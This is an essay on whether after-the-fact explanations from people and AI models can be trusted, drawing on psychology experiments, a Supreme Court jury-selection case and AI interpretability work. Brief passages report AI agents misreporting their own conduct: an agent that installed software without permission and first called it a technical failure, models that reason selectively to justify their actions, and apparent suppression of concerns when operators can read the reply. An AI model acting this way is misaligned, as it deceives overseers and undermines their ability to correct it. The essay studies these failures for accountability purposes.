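# How reliable are after-the-fact explanations as a tool of accountability, from people and from AI models?

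## What an after-the-fact explanation is and how it can go wrong

An after-the-fact explanation is an account of why a person, organisation or machine did something, given when someone asks afterwards. Courts, accident investigators, online platforms and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use these accounts to decide who or what was responsible and what should change.

Here are three invented examples of after-the-fact explanations. A platform removes a video of a beating, and the user who posted it appeals, saying she wanted to condemn the violence. An investigator asks a pilot why he shut down the engine that was still working, and he answers that the vibration seemed to come from that side. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, deletes a file. When its operator asks why, it replies that the file was a duplicate. All three answers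 are reasonable, but the listener can't tell from the answers alone whether they give the real cause of the action.

### Three questions about one action

The operator with the missing file could be asking whether the deletion was right. That depends on what the file contained, what the operator had permitted and whether a copy existed. The operator can settle this without consulting the agent. Two other questions are whether the explanation is plausible, meaning that a listener finds it convincing, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the deletion.

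Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. They worried about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation beside it, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They also imagined a system that explains its output by highlighting random content words in a text when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions with the system than without it, even though none of the highlights would show what led the model to its output.

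Whether an explanation is faithful is also a separate question from whether the decision was right. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can get something wrong and still explain faithfully how it got there. The agent might truthfully report that it took the file for a duplicate when the two files in fact differed. Or it might delete a real duplicate because it was clearing out everything older than thirty days, but then say it deleted the file because it was a duplicate. In that case the deletion does no harm and the explanation is convincing, but an operator who relies on it will improve the agent's check for duplicates, which won't stop the agent from later deleting an old file that has no copy.

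Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation only approximates the process behind a decision and loses something, so probably none will be strictly faithful. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. For accountability, a reasonable minimum is that the explanation names the factor someone would have to change to prevent a repeat.

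Part of the trouble is that "why" can be a request for a justification, a motive or a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour and so is a justification. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which would be her motive but would not justify the tax. Causes are a wider class, and include things that neither favour the action nor figure in anyone's thinking about it. Tiredness may help to explain why the pilot misjudged the vibration, though it was not his reason for shutting down the engine. Investigators who want a cause are often given a justification instead, and it may be a good one. Philosophers dispute whether a language model has motives, but the test of faithfulness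 applies whether or not it does, because some factors still produced the output.

### Where the answers come from

The pilot remembers what he saw on the instruments, what he felt through the seat and what he said to his co-pilot. He knows much less about how his brain turned all that into a decision. He fills the gap with a general theory of how pilots behave, which any other pilot could supply. The theory is often correct, and this makes his account correct too, even though he didn't observe the cause in his own mind. When the theory is wrong, he may not feel any difference. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap the thing a person chose for the one they turned down, and many people then explain a choice they never made.

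When a platform restricts a post or an account, it sends the user a statement of reasons, a notice that explains why. The person who writes the notice may not have made the decision, and the wording often comes from a template attached to a rule, such as a ban on graphic violence. Such a notice is a justification, and it can cite the right rule without showing whether an automated filter or a hurried reviewer removed the post, or whether a burst of user complaints prompted the removal.

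When overseers ask a language model to explain its conduct, they add a question to the end of the transcript of what it did, and the model reads the transcript and generates new text. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe. The model generates it in a separate run, without reference to the training data, parameters or activations (the model's internal numerical states) behind the original output. Sarkar argues that the explanation cannot reflect this information if the model cannot draw on it.

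The conclusion follows, but the premise is weaker than it seems. Most current language models use a design called the transformer. When a transformer rereads an unchanged transcript, it computes essentially the same internal states for each earlier word as it did the first time. It can draw on those states as it writes the explanation, so the information is available in principle. Experiments are needed to find out whether training has taught any model to report it.

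The transcript has often changed by the time anyone asks a model to explain what it did. Many models write a chain of thought, which is working text produced before or between their actions. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that with older Claude models the software removes earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. "Why did you delete the file?" is a new user message, so asking it removes the text most likely to hold the answer. Newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default. OpenAI describes a similar change. Its models from before GPT-5.6 do not see reasoning from earlier turns unless a developer arranges it, but GPT-5.6 does. Even with GPT-5.6, the reasoning is lost if the developer switches to a different family of models, as an investigator might do to have a newer model explain what an older one did.

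Models lose more of the record on long tasks because they can read only a limited amount of text at once, up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words) for recent Claude models. Beyond that limit, the software replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how developers can also have the software clear the results of old commands. These losses can change a model's answers substantially. In a study of one of the 2026 agent incidents, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model, Claude Mythos 5, whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged the possibility fell to almost nothing after one compaction and rose to about 40% after the next.

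### Four ways to fail

People sometimes have no access to the cause of what they did, and they do not reliably admit this. They may instead confabulate, which means giving a false account of their own reasons or memories without intending to deceive. The overseer sees a calm, fluent, sincere answer, and cross-examination will not reveal signs of lying, because the person is not lying. Almost the only clue is that the answer matches what a stranger would have guessed, which is weak evidence because strangers often guess right.

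In motivated reasoning, the explainer weighs the evidence to favour a conclusion they have a reason to want. This often starts before the action is over, which is a problem for investigators because notes made at the time will have the same slant. Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" for models that interpret evidence selectively, in ways that favour justifying their actions. An overseer sees an account that quotes real evidence correctly but resolves every doubtful point in the same direction. The natural check is to give the same evidence to someone with no stake in the outcome. Anthropic did something close to this when it showed separate copies of a model the evidence piece by piece, without the surrounding transcript.

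People can also deliberately conceal their reasons. Suppose the user knows she posted the beating for entertainment, but writes "to condemn the violence" because the platform's rules make an exception for condemnation. Her account will fit the exception suspiciously well. She will stick to it until a contrary record appears, perhaps the caption she first wrote, and then change it just enough to fit that record. Penalties can help against concealment, because she could have told the truth, but they do very little against confabulation and may only make people confabulate more carefully.

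The question and the audience can also shape the answer. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that installed software without permission. It reported the episode unprompted as a technical failure, but in a later structured debrief it described something much closer to a breach of policy. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often drew a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Claude Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. An overseer who asks only once will not see these differences. Asking again in other words, or having someone else ask, can reveal them, but consistent answers are weak evidence that the account is true, since a confabulated story can be as stable as a true one.

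A single observation may fit more than one of these failures. Anthropic takes the private-note result to suggest that the model suppresses its concerns when it communicates with humans, which would be close to concealment, but also says that the effect is not large.

### Checking an explanation against its cause

Reading an explanation more closely does not solve these problems. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation of an AI model is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. When people rate explanations, they are rating plausibility. The pilot's interviewer has much the same problem. To test an explanation, an overseer needs information about the cause from a source other than the explainer.

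One way to check an explanation is a counterfactual test, which changes one factor to see whether the action changes. If an agent says that it deleted a file because it was a duplicate, the operator can set up the same situation with a file that has no copy. If the agent deletes that one too, that is evidence against the explanation. Nobody can make a pilot face the same decision afresh, so researchers who study people usually compare groups. With a model, they can use resampling, which means running it again from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the text, to see what it does. *ReplayRCA* (2026) applies this idea to finding the step at which an agent went wrong. The procedure resets the environment to its exact state just before the suspected step, substitutes another action, and lets the agent continue alone. It repeats this several times to see how often the agent completes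 its task.

The repetition matters because a model can behave differently on identical inputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that removing a comma can change a model's output, that an edited text may look unnatural enough to affect the model's behaviour by itself, and that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. A change in behaviour after an edit is therefore weak evidence of a cause until the tester has shown that irrelevant edits do not produce the same change. The test can also miss a real cause. If the file was both a duplicate and very old, and either fact alone was enough for it to be deleted, changing only one would not prevent the deletion.

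Another source is records made during the action, such as notes, logs, recordings or a chain of thought. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, treats aviation as the gold standard of incident investigation and has the investigator begin by gathering data and reconstructing events. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes to automate part of this work by comparing the commands an agent reports with those that separate software intercepted. Mismatches include commands the agent made up or left out. For example, if an agent claims to have ruled out a network fault, the intercepted commands can show whether it ran the network check. Records are better evidence of what happened than of why. Even a chain of thought, which seems to explain why, is a self-report made earlier, and Anthropic cautions that models do not always write down everything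 that goes into an action.

An investigator can also inspect a model's internals, which isn't possible with a pilot. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) places an agent in a small text-based grid world where the researchers know the best moves. They estimate what the agent has registered about its surroundings from its activations and its explicit reports, and they intervene on both its hidden states and its written reasoning. Relevant information can be available inside the model even when it moves badly, so "it did not know" may be a false explanation of a bad move. These methods are new, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that researchers disagree about how reliable they are and that the methods require access that raises trade-secret and security concerns for developers. One of Anthropic's own tools, which turns activations into paragraphs of English, can itself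 confabulate.

So an overseer gets proxies for the cause, and the proxies can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary by task and model. Anthropic's investigators trusted chains of thought and follow-up answers more than resampling or internal inspection because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The investigators also say that both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly. Researchers' experience is a decent reason to expect fewer mistakes in interpreting the answers, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

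### How much a statement is worth

An explanation that may be unfaithful can still be evidence. Its weight is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a person or model is to give that explanation if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

likelihood ratio = P(statement | hypothesis true) ÷ P(statement | hypothesis false)

A ratio of 1 means that the statement should change nobody's mind. To use any other value, the listener multiplies the odds they gave the hypothesis beforehand by the ratio. The same formula works for a log entry or any other piece of evidence. Let the hypothesis be that the agent deleted the file because it took it for a duplicate, with invented numbers:

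- The agent answers "it was a duplicate": 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5
- The log contains a comparison of the two files just before the deletion: 0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10

An operator who started at even odds that duplication was the cause would move to 60% after seeing only the answer and to about 91% after seeing only the log. A truthful agent would nearly always give this answer, but an agent that was hiding another cause or didn't know the cause would usually give it too, so the answer is weak evidence. People often give duplication as a reason for deleting files, and that plausibility makes the answer more likely whether or not it is true.

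Multiplying the two ratios, which gives 15, or about 94%, is valid only if the answer and the log are independent given whether the hypothesis is true. An agent that has the log in its transcript when the question arrives may have taken its reason from the log, in which case its answer adds almost no evidence.

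## Experiments on people in which the real cause is known

In a counterfactual test on groups of people, psychologists change one detail of a situation for some randomly chosen participants. If the groups then behave differently, by more than chance would explain, the detail caused the difference. The researchers can then ask people why they acted as they did and compare their answers with the cause the researchers set up.

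### Stockings, detergent and the observer's guess

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reported the best-known experiments of this kind. In one, interviewers posing as market researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers then asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone said no.

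In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example they thought of in categories such as detergents. Eight of the pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to prompt the brand name Tide. On average, these pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

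Some of those reasons may have been true. One student in ten gave the expected word without having memorised the pair, so about half of those who gave it after memorising the pair would probably have done so anyway. The experiment shows that the pairs influenced some students, but not which ones. When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. Even then, their answers did not match the real influence. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as the pairs could have influenced.

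People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave students a harrowing extract from a novel, but removed a passage about a baby's messy crib from some copies. The extract moved both groups equally, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had made the extract more powerful.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for the cause of a response judge how plausibly something would lead to it, rather than consulting a memory of their own thinking. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may have asked herself why anyone enjoys parties, and then checked that the people she most disliked had not been there.

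If that is right, a stranger should be able to explain a person's behaviour about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Bellows tested this. Women read a job applicant's file, which varied in five details, such as whether it described her as physically attractive and whether she spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged her on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each judgment. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments.

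The researchers compared both sets of answers with the real effects, using correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. On the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects and the outsiders' guesses 0.98. On how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the readers' reports did not track the real effects (correlations between −0.31 and 0.14), and the outsiders did no better. Readers and outsiders agreed closely with each other on all four traits, whether they were right or wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a highly accurate report is not evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

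The result is less decisive than the correlations suggest. Each correlation rests on only five details. The researchers also averaged the answers within each group, which would hide a reader who correctly reported what influenced her if the details affected other readers differently. And they had deliberately chosen the three judgments that participants explained poorly, because earlier research suggested that some details affect those judgments in implausible ways. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge much of this. They say that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also grant that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies do not show that people could never be accurate.

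### Reasons for a choice never made

Comparing groups can't show that any one person's explanation is false, because the student who says she likes the Tide box may be right. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individuals who give a reason that must be false. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. On three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this method as a way to resume the research that Nisbett and Wilson began.

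Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. In an interview afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then explained the trick and let anyone who thought they had noticed something pick out the suspicious photographs. Including these later reports, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted a swap like that.

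When asked to explain their choices, some participants mentioned features that only the face they had not chosen had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had preferred, praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Independent raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which came from swapped rounds, and found no difference between those explanations and the rest.

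Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reporting is what needs proof. The ratings do not establish this, because true and false accounts can be equally detailed and confident. They do show that, in this setting, detail and confidence tell a listener almost nothing about whether the stated reason is real, since their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

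Researchers have also tried this trick on political opinions, which matter more to most people than which stranger's face is prettier. Before the second round of Argentina's 2015 presidential election, trained magicians questioned 56 people in Buenos Aires on 12 political issues for *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017). The magicians secretly swapped each completed form for one with some answers reversed, then asked people to justify a few of them. People noticed 40% of the reversed answers they had to justify. Those who noticed blamed their own carelessness, and none suspected a trick.

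The magicians then added up the answers on the altered form, and the total always favoured the candidate the person opposed. Nobody who supported one candidate switched to the other, although a similar experiment in Sweden had shifted voting intentions. At least in Argentina, people argued for positions they had never taken without changing how they intended to vote.

More than 3,000 people completed an online version, and those who received altered answers left 55% of them uncorrected. This version moved each answer only slightly past the middle of the scale, so people had little reason to correct it. Even when people did not ask to change the altered answers, they were less confident in them than in their real ones. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, but the same pattern would appear if some people had consciously noticed the changes and chosen not to correct them.

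### Noticing without saying so

Several results suggest that participants who stay silent in choice-blindness experiments have often noticed the change, although researchers usually count their silence as a failure to notice. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate faces on a ten-point scale and then showed them some of their ratings shifted by three points. Participants objected to about 41% of the false ratings. When the researchers later revealed that they had changed some ratings and asked for the originals, participants gave the false rating in fewer than 3% of cases. They recalled the exact original a little under half the time, as often for altered ratings as for untouched ones. The false ratings had therefore not replaced the true ones in memory, whatever the reason for participants'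 silence.

In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues ran the face experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. Only 12 mentioned a swap while it was happening. Another 12 mentioned it when a questionnaire asked whether they had noticed any problems with the task. Taya and colleagues caution that some of these late reports may be guesses or confabulations.

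Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed two experiments to separate noticing a swap from reporting it. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen, and the computer showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 rounds. The researchers measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, they told participants that some pictures had been swapped and asked them to mark the switched pairs on a sheet showing all 30. In the second experiment, they repeated the procedure with 23 people and black-and-white faces, which are closer to the 2005 materials.

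| Study | Pictures | Reported during the task | Found by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Printed faces | 13% of swaps | At most 26% of swaps, including those reported earlier |
| Taya and colleagues | Faces on a screen | 17% of swaps | 75% of participants had reported a problem |
| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Colour photographs | 56% of swaps | 84% of swaps marked on the sheet |
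| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | Black-and-white faces | 60% of swaps | 43% of swaps marked on the sheet |

With colour photographs, participants later marked 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time, and wrongly marked only about 3% of the pairs that the computer had not swapped. Their pupils had also widened at the unmentioned swaps. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for whichever picture was in front of them.

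The faces gave a weaker result. Participants marked only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, and their pupils widened even at swaps that they neither mentioned nor marked later. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, or their pupils may have reacted to swaps they were never aware of. Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of unreported noticing conclusive, which seems fair for the colour photographs. It leaves open how much of the 2005 result would hold up, because an experimenter handed those participants a card, so they could not blame an odd picture on a slip of the finger as people using a screen can.

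The claim that people are simply unaware of their choices therefore looks too strong, but their explanations are no more reliable. A participant who notices the wrong picture and makes up a reason for liking it to oblige the interviewer isn't confabulating, because she knows she didn't choose it. Her listener still hears the same false account. Better questions can help with a participant like her, though not with one who has no reason to give. In the colour-photograph experiment, every participant claimed to have noticed the trick once the researchers explained it. That claim is easy to make after the fact, so the marked sheets are better evidence.

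People who object to an outcome can also be wrong about what they chose. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people would reject with great confidence an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action. They seem to have judged what they had chosen partly from their hand movements.

### Motives people would rather not name

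Accountability matters most when the real reason for a decision would be embarrassing or illegal. The person explaining the decision then has a motive to give a different reason, which people who preferred the stockings on the right did not have. American jury selection is a good place to study this. Each side may dismiss a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason, but may not dismiss them because of their race. If the opposing lawyer objects to a dismissal, the lawyer who made it has to offer a reason that does not involve race.

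Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, asked college students, law students and practising lawyers to play the prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant. Each had one dismissal left and two potential jurors, a journalist who had written about police misconduct and an advertising executive who was sceptical of statistics. Half saw photographs of a Black journalist and a white executive, and the other half saw the reverse.

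Participants dismissed the Black juror 63% of the time. They dismissed the journalist 77% of the time when he was Black and 53% when he was white. Only the photographs differed, so race must have decided the choice for roughly a quarter of participants or more. Just 7% mentioned race when explaining their choice. Nearly all the others cited the journalist's articles or the executive's doubts about statistics, either of which could worry a prosecutor. No single explanation looks suspicious. The bias appears only when someone compares many decisions about jurors who differ in nothing but race, and real trials never allow that comparison.

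People can change how much weight they give reasons like these to suit their choice. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, asked men to choose between two candidates for a construction job, one with more education and one with more experience. When the man had more education, participants tended to choose him and to stress education. When the woman had more education, they still tended to choose the man, and fewer said education mattered most.

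Neither experiment can distinguish concealment from motivated reasoning. Some of the mock prosecutors surely knew that race had influenced them and concealed it. Others may have found the journalist's articles about the police more worrying because he was Black, and sincerely reported that worry. The distinction matters to someone deciding whether to punish a prosecutor. It matters much less to the juror, who is dismissed either way, or to an overseer trying to prevent more such dismissals, who has to address the influence of race in both cases.

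### Answerable before the decision, or only after it

People who will have to explain themselves might at least decide more carefully. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that whether they do depends heavily on when they learn they will be questioned and what they will be asked about.

Having to justify an opinion improves people's thinking only under narrow conditions. They think harder and criticise their own reasoning more when they learn, before forming the opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if this person is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants read the evidence in a murder case. Early evidence ordinarily sways people more than the same evidence placed late. This did not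 happen when participants knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict, but it did when they learned this only afterwards, presumably because they had already read the evidence carelessly.

Asking people to justify a choice they have already committed to tends to make them defend it. They look for more arguments in its favour and become less willing to see merit in the alternative. If they know the audience's view before they commit, many move towards it, which takes less effort than thinking the question through.

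The review also distinguishes accountability for process (how someone reached a decision) from accountability for outcome (how well it turned out). In experiments on failing investments, people who had to answer for the outcome were more inclined to keep putting money into a bad project, as if to prove that the original decision had been sound, while those who had to answer for their process were less inclined to. Process accountability also tended to make people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

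Accountability doesn't correct every bias. The extra effort can lead people to consider irrelevant details they would otherwise ignore, or to pick a compromise because it is easy to defend. Nor does it correct for an influence they don't know about. A shopper who expected to justify her choice of stockings might have inspected the weave for longer and still chosen the pair at the right-hand end of the table.

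These experiments measure the quality of a decision more than the truth of the explanation that follows, but they are still relevant to when people should be asked for explanations. An inquiry that opens only after something has gone wrong questions people who have already committed themselves, and does so because of the outcome, which are the two conditions that most encourage self-defence. If a standing rule requires certain decisions to be reviewed however they turn out, people know about the review while they can still think differently.

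### When people do know their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson's critics have long argued that the experiments asked people the wrong things. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued from how memory works that people can report what they are currently paying attention to. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem therefore gives usable evidence about the steps, as long as she only voices her thoughts and doesn't stop to explain them. Just after a short task, people can still recall much of that information. Reports become unreliable when the interviewer waits too long, asks about something the person never paid attention to, or asks a general "why" that invites a theory. Many of the questions Nisbett and Wilson relied on were of this last sort. To say whether position affected her choice, a shopper would have to know what she would have chosen from a different arrangement,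 and she can't learn that by remembering the choice she made.

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks set out four requirements for a fair test of awareness. The test should be reliable, so that a wish to please the experimenter or look sensible does not distort the answer. It should be relevant, covering the information that drove the decision. It should be immediate. It should also be sensitive, with the same cues available when people report as when they chose. They argue that much of the evidence for unconscious influences fails at least one of these requirements. In *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, a commentary on their review, Uhlmann discusses the difficulty of proving that awareness is absent, since a test that finds none may not have been sensitive enough.

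Newell and Shanks say that the stockings study fails on relevance. Shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right. If a shopper compared each pair with the one before and preferred the newer pair unless it seemed worse, she would always choose the one on the far right, because all four were identical. She would have decided by comparing quality, as she said, and position would have mattered only because it set the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare her to a woman who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

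This is a good defence of the shopper's honesty, although nobody asked the shoppers whether they had used such a rule. Even if she was honest, her answer about quality would not help a shop make comparisons fairer. The shop would need to know that the order mattered, because the stockings did not differ in quality. An explanation can describe a person's reasoning correctly and still omit the factor that someone would have to change.

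Newell and Shanks also point to later experiments in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. The strongest evidence of that kind comes from a newer study, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), in which people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate from each person's choices how much weight that person had given to each attribute, then compared these weights with the ones the person reported.

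The reported weights closely matched the estimated ones, with an average within-person correlation of 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. The average was 0.57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch a trailer for one of the films they chose. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Decision scientists who read a description of the home studies had expected a correlation of about 0.44, and only 3 of 147 predicted a figure as high as 0.80.

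Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's own standard. They showed each participant's 100 choices to an observer, and paid observers according to how accurately they worked out the weights. Participants received no such bonus but were still more accurate, averaging about 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for films, against the observers' 0.63 and 0.32. So people seem to know something about their own choices that a well-informed outsider doesn't, although Morris and colleagues accept that this knowledge might come from familiarity with their own tastes and habits rather than from watching themselves decide. For homes, observers could also work out much of what participants could have told them from the full record of choices, without any explanation.

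People were less accurate in describing how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had relied on one or weighed several. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured reliably predicted who would do well, including questionnaires about how much insight people felt they had. An investigator therefore can't identify reliable witnesses by asking people how well they know themselves.

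*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose between schools, had less encouraging results. In about 16% of choices, parents would have picked a different school had they applied the weights they claimed to use. The importance they assigned to each attribute correlated only about 0.39, on average, with the weight their choices revealed. That correlation is across parents, one attribute at a time, whereas the 0.80 is across nine attributes within one person, so the gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks.

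### What separates the accurate reports from the false ones

The homes experiment made it easier for people to explain their choices accurately. The attributes were listed in a table and changed from one choice to the next, so participants could see which changes mattered to them. All of the attributes were respectable reasons to prefer a home. Participants were also told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would be questioned afterward. The stockings experiment offered almost none of these advantages. Each shopper saw one arrangement and made one choice, and she was influenced by a factor she would not have accepted as a reason even if someone had pointed it out.

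After an accident or a disputed decision, people are usually asked about a single action, as in the stocking experiment, but much later. In every experiment described here, people gave their reasons within the same session, often within seconds. Nisbett and Wilson expected accounts to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what was present and fill the gap from general theory. Ericsson and Simon, who disagreed with them on much else, also thought that delay made reports worse. The error rates in these experiments may therefore understate how often people's explanations are wrong after weeks or months.

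An investigator can ask about things the person may still remember, such as what they looked at and what they noticed next. A question like "Would you have done the same if she had been white?" instead requires them to predict what they would have done in a situation that never happened, and their answer deserves about as much trust as a thoughtful stranger's. Morris and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to choices involving social bias, where people may prefer not to know what influenced them, or may know and prefer not to say.

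Even a perfectly accurate report of someone's weights would not show whether the candidate's sex affected the decision. A man who rejects the better-educated woman and says that experience counted most may be right about the weight he gave to experience, but he leaves out that he would have given it less weight if the woman had been the one who had it. Morris and colleagues could ignore this problem because their model assumed that each person's weights stayed the same, which was reasonable for kitchens and traffic. For the construction job, the weights changed with the candidate's sex, and asking how much education or experience mattered would not have revealed that.

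## Explanations to courts and accident investigators, checked against records

Psychologists can test an explanation for dismissing a juror by swapping the photographs on two jurors' files and seeing whether the decision changes. A court has only a single dismissal to examine, so it has to check the explanation in some other way. The best check is against a record that the person made while deciding, without expecting anyone to compare it with the reasons given later.

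### The prosecutor's list

Many mock prosecutors in the jury-selection experiment seem to have broken the ban on dismissing jurors because of their race. American courts enforce that ban through a procedure from *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). A defendant who objects must first point to circumstances that suggest race played a part, such as the dismissal of every Black candidate. The prosecutor must then give a reason that does not involve race. Finally, the judge decides whether the defendant has proved deliberate discrimination.

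The prosecutor's reason for dismissing a prospective juror doesn't have to be good, so the procedure depends on the judge's ability to tell whether it is the real reason. Stephen Lanier, who led the prosecution of Timothy Foster for murder in Georgia in 1987, said at the time, "All I have to do is have a race-neutral reason," according to The New York Times. His team dismissed all four remaining Black prospective jurors, and an all-white jury convicted Foster, who is Black, and sentenced him to death. The trial judge accepted Lanier's reasons. Nineteen years after the trial, Foster's lawyers used Georgia's public records law to obtain the prosecution's notes, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Foster v. Chatman*.

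According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the file held four copies of the jury list on which someone had highlighted the names of Black candidates in green, with a key explaining the colour. One of the prosecutors had also written a list headed "definite NO's". The first five names on it were the five Black candidates who had qualified to serve. The sixth was a white woman who had said she wasn't sure she could impose a death sentence.

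Lanier had given the trial court eleven reasons for dismissing one of the five, Marilyn Garrett, and a detailed story of how he decided. He said he had marked her as "questionable" and chose to dismiss her only on the morning of jury selection, when the court excused another Black candidate and left him with a dismissal to spare. But Garrett was on the list of definite noes. The justices found that the rest of the record undermined other reasons he gave. Lanier said Garrett was too young at 34, but he had accepted eight white candidates under 36. He objected that she was divorced, but he had accepted three of the four divorced white candidates. He also said the defence had barely questioned her about insanity, alcohol or publicity, but the transcript contains about a dozen such questions.

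His reasons for rejecting Eddie Hood, another Black candidate, changed over time. Before the trial, Lanier said his only concern was that Hood had a son of about Foster's age who had been convicted of "basically the same thing", though the son's crime was stealing hubcaps. At a later hearing, Lanier said the "bottom line" was that Hood belonged to the Church of Christ, whose members he thought reluctant to vote for death. He claimed that three other members had been excused because they opposed the death penalty. In fact, one was excused because she was pregnant, one for giving answers too unclear to interpret, and one because she had already made up her mind about Foster's guilt. The file also contained a note that the church left views on the death penalty to each member, followed by the words "No Black Church".

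The Court found, by seven votes to one, that race had substantially motivated both dismissals. It also said that Lanier's reasons for dismissing Garrett had seemed "reasonable enough" on their face, which is presumably why the trial judge accepted them. A prosecutor might honestly have had any one of these reasons, so each was weak evidence either way. Giving eleven reasons made the explanation look thorough, but it also gave the justices more claims to check.

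The notes have limits as evidence. Nobody could establish who wrote some of them, including the one about the church, and the justices gave them weight partly because they fitted the rest of the evidence. The list of definite noes gives no reasons for the names on it. It was so damaging because it contradicted Lanier's story about when he had decided, which made the rest of his account hard to believe. The file also contained a draft statement by the prosecution's investigator that recommended Garrett "if we had to pick a black juror". Someone crossed that passage out before the prosecution filed the statement, so it wasn't in the version the trial court saw.

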